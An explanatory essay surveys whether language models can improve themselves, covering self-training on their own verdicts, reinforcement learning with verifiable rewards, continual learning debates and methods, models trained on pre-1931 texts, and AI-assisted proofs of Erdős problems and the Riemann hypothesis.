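A more direct test is to train the same model twice, once on its own verdicts and once with an answer key. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight and her claim would be true, which would make Bob a knave. So Bob is lying, which makes Ann's claim true and Ann a knight. Each additional person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

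The main model was Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. It wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. Solutions with mixed verdicts were discarded, and training then raised the probability of the approved solutions relative to the rejected ones. In the comparison runs, solutions were checked against the answer key instead. The table gives the share of test puzzles solved.

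| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round, answer key | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Own verdicts, then answer key on harder puzzles | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| Answer key, then answer key on harder puzzles | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

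The first three training runs used only puzzles with two or three people, but the model also improved on puzzles with up to eight. Three rounds of self-marking achieved less than one round with the answer key. The last two rows suggest that the key is not needed from the start, since a round of self-marking followed by a round with the key did as well overall as two rounds with the key. In the reverse order, with self-marking on the harder puzzles, the model reached at most 48.0%, presumably because its verdicts were least reliable on the hardest puzzles.

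A version with 12 billion weights came much closer. When it could criticize its solutions and revise them before training, its score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with an answer key. But the self-trained model also learned from its revisions, while the answer key was used only to sort first attempts. With only 1 billion weights, the model gained nothing from revising and often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

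Gains were smaller on mathematical questions without a simple answer to check. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 75.8% to 77.4% on one maths test and did not improve on another. Qi and colleagues also found that self-marking raised accuracy on a single attempt but left pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, mostly unchanged. This is the expected result of sharpening, which makes the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

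### When checking relies on memory

Logic puzzles are a favourable case because a model can check a proposed solution step by step. It can't do that for a factual question, such as who won a certain match. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on a set of trivia questions. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than one point. They reason that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so it has no more information when checking an answer than when producing one.

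Models find it easier to confirm a fact than to state it mainly when they have only half learned it, much as a person may recognize a name without being able to recall it. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to state facts sooner than the ability to confirm them. The gap usually closed once a model had seen a fact often enough.

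The same pattern appeared in large commercial models. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores proposed to it and rejected 88% of false ones. Filtering answers with those error rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% among the answers kept. However, the researchers supplied the false scores, whereas in self-improvement the model produces the false answers itself and is therefore more likely to accept them. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues saw almost no benefit on trivia.

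Self-checking has a further weakness when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. The training texts had never said that the old answer was now false.

### New abilities or better odds?

Developers can check a model's work without relying on its own judgment. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. This method contributed much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. But the model learns only from its own attempts, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do.

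Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, because average accuracy can rise even when training makes a model stop solving problems it used to solve occasionally. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, then after training solve the first in 90% of attempts and the second never.

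| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts, the base model solves almost everything and the trained model solves only half.

Across several model families and tests in mathematics, programming and image-based reasoning, the trained models solved more problems than the base models when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem.

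A model given many attempts may also guess a numerical answer correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school maths questions. For 24 of 25 such problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR keeps a model within the abilities of its base model, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can extend them. A developer whose model is already the strongest available cannot use that second method.

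Several papers support the idea that RLVR mostly sharpens. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside exploration, the training mainly reweights solutions that the model already samples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the model's final output but not how the network internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. The title of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) states that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. However, its overview of the debate also cites Liu and colleagues, who argue that longer training does expand what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training with a curriculum expands a model's abilities beyond those of the base model.

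*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) is the most useful reply because it tracks individual problems. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, including some from a test outside the training material. Over time, it also became unable to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when training makes new ones solvable, so Yue's comparison of totals does not show that training added nothing.

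A model can also fail a problem 256 times even though the problem is within its reach. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. For some of the newly solvable problems, training may therefore only have made rare successes common. But that can still give a model an ability it lacked in practice. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, it completes the solution 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but it now solves a problem that no realistic number of attempts would have solved before, and it can learn from those successes. The base model's abilities are therefore a poor guide to how far training can go, as long as an outside check keeps distinguishing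 right solutions from wrong ones.

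## Can a model keep learning after training ends?

Reinforcement learning with a reliable outside check can keep extending a model's abilities, but it ends when the developer releases the model, and from then on the model's ability to learn new things is limited. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers often put continual learning first when they list what AI still lacks.

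Continual learning means learning from experience after the main training ends, retaining what was learned, and building on it. A chatbot that saves a user's favourite colour to a file has learned something lasting, but it doesn't build on that knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, counts any useful change to an agent's weights, or to anything else it keeps, such as notes, as continual learning. By that definition, a model whose weights never change can qualify by updating its notes. The dispute is over how much a model can learn this way.

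### Generation, selection and accumulation

Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, uses this example in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, an essay on whether an AI's capabilities might suddenly improve faster than its good behaviour. He says such open-ended learning involves generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on them. Evolution does the same through mutation, survival and inheritance.

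Selection can rely on outside evidence, as when an experiment fails or a company goes bankrupt, or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Evolution relies only on outside evidence, while mathematicians built their subject almost entirely through discernment, long before programs could check a proof. AI systems that taught themselves chess or formal mathematics had a program that could check every result perfectly, but no such program exists for economics, law or running a business.

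The researcher Quintin Pope argued that a system can learn by itself wherever it has a generation-verification gap, meaning that it can judge answers better than it can produce them. Byrnes thinks this overlooks how people's discernment improves with practice, even when nobody tells them the right answers. When language models train on their own verdicts, by contrast, the gap tends to close within a few rounds.

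Byrnes also rejects counting an AI's new datasets and training runs as a way to measure how far it has gone beyond human knowledge. He argues that progress requires both evidence and the discernment to use it well. Some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and some make it with published data that nobody had analysed properly.

Byrnes imagines a cynical reader objecting that human discernment may not be worth much, because the fields without outside evidence, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, are the ones that have barely advanced in fifty years. He grants that the objection is partly true but finds it far too strong. The truer it is, the less a model loses from poor discernment, since a model with tools can also collect outside evidence.

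He wrote the essay when o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was current. He thought such models lacked selection that accumulates, though he did not claim that they lacked discernment, since their chains of thought already contained passages identifying ideas that did not fit. A person who finds a mistake drops the belief for good, and in a healthy science the next textbook leaves it out. A model's correction lasted only as long as its context window, and its training stayed partly tied to what people already knew. He left open whether models would have all three ingredients within a year, and whether OpenAI's unreleased models were already acquiring them.

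### Can a frozen network imitate a learner?

Perhaps a model can accumulate knowledge without changing its weights. A model that has seen enough examples of learning might pick up how to learn, and then do so within its context window. Byrnes argued against this in March 2026 with an example from video games.

A deep Q-network is a program that starts with random weights and learns to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. Suppose researchers record one of these programs learning Breakout over a million steps, then train a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict its every move. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue playing from where the recording stopped. The original program would keep improving and find strategies it had never used, but would the transformer do the same?

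Byrnes thinks a fixed network cannot imitate long stretches of another program's learning, because its temporary activity would have to reproduce what the other program does by rewriting its weights millions of times. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible computer program would find the learning program and run it, but a transformer is limited to what its own layers can compute. One reader added that the number of successive learning steps a transformer can imitate while producing one token is at most proportional to its number of layers, however long its context window is. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of learning. He thinks it can imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the years of change through which that person would create a branch nobody has written about.

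A reader, glazgogabgolab, cited as a counterexample a paper in which a frozen imitator seemed to outperform the learner it had copied. Byrnes replied that the graph showed only the early part of the learner's history, while the imitator had probably also trained on the later, better part. Someone who watches a friend fail at a game for an hour and finally win can then win quickly without having learned how to learn. The reader agreed about that graph but remained somewhat confident in other results. A simple, decisive test would be to end the recording of the learner while it is still improving and see whether the imitator gets better than anything in the recording. Byrnes knew of no paper that reported such a result.

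### Learning linear algebra from the window

In Byrnes's other thought experiment, developers train a language model on texts from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes firmly predicts that the model could not build on the subject.

Linear algebra is a good test because its concepts depend on one another. For example, a matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which points in a new direction. It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long but points in the same direction, so mathematicians call (1, 1) an eigenvector of this matrix. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without knowing how a matrix acts on a list, and a textbook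 contains hundreds of such links.

To produce a token, a transformer sends the text once through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. This is called a forward pass. Information moves up the stack and along the text, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. If understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than there are layers, the model can't do it in a single pass. The next pass starts from the bottom layer with the same weights, so the model is no closer to understanding the textbook.

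A student can spend weeks on the first chapter of a textbook, and by the end her brain has changed so that sentences she once couldn't understand help her with the next chapter. Byrnes points out that her notes can't replace this learning, because if she sent them back to her earlier self, that earlier self would still have to spend the weeks studying. He argues that a model's chain of thought, like a few more pages of the textbook, gives the model more to read but doesn't replace the learning either.

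The main reply came from a commenter whom another participant calls Alex. Alex agreed that the number of layers strictly limits how many steps in a row a model can perform in one pass, but said that written reasoning removes this limit. The model can turn the results from its top layers into text, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 100,000 steps in a row.

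An example with invented numbers illustrates where the two disagree. Suppose linear algebra is a ladder of concepts, each rung takes ten layers to understand, and eigenvectors are the eighth rung. A model with 60 layers reaches the sixth rung in its first pass. If the second pass also needs all 60 layers to reach the sixth rung, writing hasn't helped, which is Byrnes's view. But if the model writes an explanation that lets the next pass grasp the first six rungs in 20 layers, the remaining 40 layers are enough for four more rungs, which takes it past eigenvectors.

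Byrnes doubts that such an explanation exists, because textbooks already contain the best ones people have found. But people wrote those for other people. Alex suggested that reinforcement learning could train a model to write many versions of an explanation, suited to its own lower layers, and to switch to another when one doesn't help.

Alex also pointed to the results that a model stores for each token it has read, which later tokens can look up. A passage explaining matrices might leave behind a stored representation of the concept, which would affect the next token much as changed weights would. Another commenter objected that each layer can read only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so a low layer can get the rich results of the high layers only through the written text. Text carries far less information than a layer's internal state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens,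 each token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Alex accepted this description but still thought that models might manage despite the limit.

By the end, the two agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning. Byrnes thought real understanding has to be in the weights. Alex still found it plausible that further scaling would be enough, though slightly less so than at the start, and accepted that learning methods designed for the purpose might be needed. Byrnes has shown that one pass has a limit. His conclusion about long chains of thought also depends on a prediction that no text can shorten the learning process enough, which nobody had tested. The closest evidence comes from models trained only on old texts.

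A model may not need to keep learning after training to improve itself. Alex argued that AI research doesn't require learning the equivalent of a whole new field, because statistics, machine learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and many improvements to AI need hardly any new ones. Byrnes did not dispute this in the exchange, and he concedes something similar about programming. He reckons that a model's training includes more code than a person could read in a century, so it can do tasks that take a programmer eight hours by recombining what it already knows. He also warns readers not to conclude from his argument that language models could never lead to superintelligence.

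### Notes, long windows and changed weights

Earlier researchers in continual learning assumed that learning happens in a separate training stage, changes the model's weights, and works by small numerical corrections. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats each of these as a choice engineers can now make differently.

The easiest way for a model to keep learning after training is to save notes and leave its weights unchanged. An agent that has lost an hour to a bug can write a line about it in a file and read that line before the next job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory together can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. Byrnes responds by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of a thousand textbooks and asked to design a cheaper laser sensor. Every entry would send him to another entry that he couldn't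 understand.

That is a fair picture of the concept limit, but most jobs don't put a model in this position. A model that already knows what tests and versions are can immediately use a note saying that the tests in some folder need an old version of a program. Notes can therefore largely overcome the learning limit without changing the concept limit.

Longer context windows also require no change to a model's weights. One of Google's older models had a window of about two million tokens, or some 25 novels, according to *Transformer*. But in the standard design the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, reduced the computing resources needed for documents that many users ask about. They replaced the results stored for every token with a much smaller set, trained in advance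 on practice conversations about the document so that the model would answer as if it had the full text. This let a system handle 26 times as much traffic at the same quality.

Changing the weights is the obvious way to make knowledge permanent, but its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what the network had learned before. A toy model with three weights, all set to 5, shows why. It answers question A by adding the first and second weights, which gives 10, the correct answer. It answers question B by adding the second and third, which also gives 10, but the correct answer is 20. Training on B alone raises the second and third weights equally until both are 10. The model now gets B right, but its answer to A has become 15 because both answers use the second weight.

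| | Weights | Answer to A (correct: 10) | Answer to B (correct: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 10 |
| After training on B only | 5, 10, 10 | 15 | 20 |
| A setting that satisfies both | 5, 5, 15 | 10 | 20 |

The network had room for both answers, but nothing in the training on B preserved A. Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer, some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more. Mixing old examples in with the new ones works, but it makes each update more expensive.

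Another method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights in one layer contains nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA might add the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for adjusting recipes but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

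Training even a small addition takes time. Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, avoids that training for each new document. A second network, trained beforehand, reads the document and produces the addition that fine-tuning would have taken many steps to reach. When a reader cited this as evidence against him, Byrnes replied that it was a clever idea but not what he meant by real continual learning. The method quickly moves a document's content into the weights, but that doesn't show whether a model could use it to build up a new field, one addition on top of another.

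Google's researchers have tried changing the architecture instead. Their Titans design puts a small memory network next to a frozen main one and updates the small one when it gets surprising input. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, has some layers that change immediately and others that stay stable. A model built this way beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just forgets a little less. Google had not tested whether the model could learn new skills in realistic settings, and it was tiny, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

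Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has an interest in that claim because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

### Eight methods compared

Claims for these methods are hard to compare, because their inventors usually test them on different things. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper from July, gave eight of them the same sequences of tasks, mostly with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model learned in stages, and after every stage it took the tests for all the stages. If R(i, k) is its accuracy on task k after stage i, then

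forgetting or gain on task k = R(final, k) − R(k, k)

A model that scores 70% on its first task right after learning it and 50% at the end has lost 20 percentage points. The researchers also measured whether earlier stages helped with a task the model had not yet trained on.

Three of the methods did best or worst in most of the tests. The first repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score highest. The second, self-distillation, changes the model's weights but pulls each new version towards the previous version's answers. The third is reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

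| What changes | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn: using tools, finance, biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | Rewritten instructions improved finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Facts in Wikipedia, over four monthly copies | Reinforcement learning picked up some changes without harming other facts | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed, from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
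| Faint patterns in company reports, year by year | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years | Reinforcement learning and rewritten instructions got worse on later years |

Self-distillation did well in two situations and badly in the other for the same reason. Staying close to the previous version protects old skills and stops the model from chasing noise. When the world has changed, though, the previous version is the one with the outdated facts. Reinforcement learning had the opposite trouble. It worked when the answer key was reliable, but whether a share price rises in the month after a company report is largely luck, so the reward often reinforced bad reasoning. (The 62% deserves some caution, because fewer later years remain to be tested as training goes on, and those few may have been easier.)

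Learning new facts was hard for every method. Rewritten instructions scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1, but they damaged the model's answers about unchanged facts. Two methods of compressing context, including the one from Eyuboglu and colleagues, preserved what the model knew but added little.

In the fourth test, which was closer to ordinary work, an agent had to carry out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A frozen model with 32 billion weights completed 32.4% of the three-step chains without help and 46.5% with a playbook of advice drawn from earlier attempts. The smaller Qwen3-8B completed none before fine-tuning and 40% after it, but it learned from a stronger agent's successes, not from its own experience. Both models completed almost none of the ten-step chains.

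*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that continual learning involves more than one capability and that different kinds of change call for different methods. Most of its results come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so they are better evidence of which trade-offs exist than of what the largest models could do.

### What developers have shipped

At the start of 2026, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas was predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" within the year. At that time, Transformer reported, the leading chatbots' apparent memory was still a separate database that they could consult.

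Products that learn from use have since appeared, mainly for particular jobs. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has retrained its Composer model on data from customers' sessions as often as every five hours. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a company with 18 employees, has opened a platform that automatically retrains an open model using feedback on its performance at work. One customer, Harvey, uses it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts. In both cases, the model's weights keep changing after release. But a company sets up the process and decides what counts as good work, and the model improves at a job it already does. No large developer appears to have released a general chatbot that permanently learns from each conversation.

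Even if the technique works, there are reasons to be cautious about using it. Transformer notes that users could teach such a model to be racist, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing.

A more unusual experiment let a model change its own weights directly. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, describes a November preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues. They gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, along with graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.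 Smaller models made no edit or broke themselves. No outside group had yet repeated the work.

The experiment had two of Byrnes's three ingredients. The model generated edits and selected among them, using the graded answers as outside evidence. But every session restarted from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one.

Learning can also accumulate from one model to the next. One of Byrnes's readers imagined a million copies of a model each gathering a week of experience, which is used to train the model's successor a month later. Byrnes answered that this is continual learning, and that he doubts it would work for long. He argued that the model would reach some wrong conclusions, training would turn them into confident beliefs, and those would lead to further mistakes. Outside checks such as software tests reduce that danger, as they do in other self-training.

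## Can a model reach ideas absent from its training data?

One way to test the concept limit is to train a model on texts that lack an idea and see whether it comes up with the idea anyway. Byrnes imagined removing every trace of a subject such as linear algebra, but it would be easier to leave out everything written after a certain date. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), Hassabis thought that existing systems did not generate hypotheses of that calibre.

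### Models trained on old texts

The best-documented model of this kind is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they used the same design and amount of computation to train a "modern twin" on text from the web.

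The vintage model scored lower on average, partly because many test questions concern things that did not exist in 1930. Leaving those questions out roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Transcription errors probably explain some of the remaining difference. Scanning software garbles old print, and in a separate experiment, models trained on its output achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

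Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program. They put a few short Python programs in the context window and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each. One example program encoded a word by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. A vintage model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which Levine and colleagues think suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. The modern models did far better. These results fit Byrnes's view that a model can learn a few steps from its context window but not a whole subject. However, the vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale, as his opponent Alex would expect.

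A vintage model can also get an answer right because later facts leaked into its training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. An earlier talkie with 7 billion weights could list Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the larger version can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Fine-tuning also exposed the chat version to modern influence, because Claude judged its answers. If talkie described a later discovery, researchers would first have to rule out that the discovery appeared in its training data.

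Michael Hla tested the physics question in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with the observations that led physicists to relativity and quantum theory. By his account, it sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but it was too small for meaningful reasoning. The prompts helped considerably, because Hla could use hindsight to pick the few measurements that would overturn existing theories. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of measurements and did not know which ones mattered in this way. Small models also have little space for reasoning. A related model, mhla's *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion weights and a window of 2,048 tokens, so the observations and all reasoning about them must fit into roughly 1,500 words.

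A correct sentence doesn't prove that a model has a theory behind it. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million weights. The only astronomy in its training texts was Earth-centred, but it occasionally wrote that the Earth moves. A version without extra training on astronomy wrote such sentences more often than the version with it, so they probably did not come from reasoning about astronomy. The paper treats them as chance recombinations of phrases, though it does not completely rule out that such a model could reason its way to a sun-centred system. Recombination can also produce nonsense. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) tested a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

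Failures by such small models are weak evidence about large ones. The modern twin was presumably trained on text about relativity, but nobody expects it to invent the next theory of gravity either. So when talkie fails to invent something, the cause may be weak reasoning rather than missing concepts. A success would be much more informative if researchers could rule out that the idea had leaked into the training data.

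Larger vintage models may help, but the supply of old text may limit how strong they can get. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the summer of 2026. In September, *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, still used the version with 13 billion weights. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough old text for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Current models are far stronger than that, so old text alone may never be enough to run Hassabis's test at their level.

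### Why a larger model might fail too

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that making language models larger would not help. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they can deduce conclusions from rules and generalize from data. He thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but that it could not arrive at those assumptions itself.

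His reason is that training corrects a model only where its predictions are wrong, and Newton's theory was hardly ever wrong. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks that a system built to reduce error would have added the planet too. Einstein instead imagined a person in free fall, who would not feel their own weight, and Zahavy concludes that such leaps depend on physical experience. (Every physicist of the time had a body, so that can be only part of the explanation.)

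The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes an experiment that supports the first half of Misra's argument. Researchers at the two universities trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them well but had not learned Newton's law of gravitation, the kind of failure Misra expects.

However, the experiment concerns a model that only learned to predict. A model that writes out a chain of thought can consider a theory even if it didn't need that theory to correct a prediction error, and reinforcement learning can reward the theory if a verifier can identify its merits. No program can reliably identify the merits of a theory in physics, though in mathematics a proof checker can at least establish that an argument is correct.

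### An overlooked combination

Open mathematical problems also reduce the risk of leakage, because a proof that nobody has written cannot be in the training data. In 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve one of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) credits the AI with the main logical breakthrough.

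The problem, number 1196 on a public list, dates from 1966 and concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set 4, 6, 9 is primitive, but 4, 6, 12 is not, because 4 divides 12. For every member a, one calculates

1 / (a × log a)

and adds up the results. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are very large, the total cannot be much more than 1. The best limit anyone had proved was about 1.399.

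Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the solution using random chains of numbers. A chain starts at some number n, and at each step one divides by a power of a prime, chosen at random, until only 1 is left. The probability of choosing a particular power of the prime p is log p / log n. From 12, there are three possible steps:

| Divide 12 by | Next number | Probability |
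|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12, or 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12, or 44% |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12, or 28% |

The probabilities add up to 100% because 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Each number in a chain divides the one before it, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. Running the process in reverse gives chains that start at 1 and grow. Such a chain passes through a large number n with probability very close to 1/(n × log n). For a primitive set of large numbers, Erdős's total is therefore almost the same as the probability that a random chain contains a member of the set, so the total can't be much more than 1.

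GPT-5.4 Pro produced the initial proof in an autonomous run, and the human authors then reworked and checked it. Mathematicians have used both of its ingredients, weights from the von Mangoldt function and random chains of this type, for more than a century. Yet Alexeev and colleagues write that mathematicians seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Jared Lichtman, a co-author who had worked on the problem for years, compared it to a chess opening that players had neglected out of habit. Terence Tao, another co-author, said that the AI's proof had revealed a tighter connection between two areas than anyone had made explicit, though in hindsight earlier work contained hints of it.

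The combination was also useful for other problems. A similar run proved another conjecture from 1966. The model also helped find a short new proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture, which Lichtman had already proved by other means.

### Hundreds of results, and one famous one

Well-known successes can make models seem to succeed more often than they do, since failed attempts rarely make the news. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems within a fixed budget. Google DeepMind's researchers reported nine solved Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

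On October 6, OpenAI published 722 maths manuscripts by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he admits in *After the heroes* (2026) that he did not understand any of them. A check like his confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

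Both kinds of check were carried out within a day for the year's most famous result. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers, is zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2.

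The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

Mathematicians had long expected that this problem would require something new. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that solving it would take either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between separate areas. The dispute about language models is roughly over whether they can produce the first or only the second, and nobody yet knows which the proof contains.

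Early impressions of how new the ideas are differ between the two proofs. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that this proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had never put together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. The groups that certified it look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", in the English text that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces. But checking a proof's steps by program does not show whether it contains a new idea or a very long use of old ones. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

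The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The first objection is true, but mathematicians can still use the result. They have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on that assumption. As for the second, most published proofs also fall short of full certainty, because human referees make mistakes.

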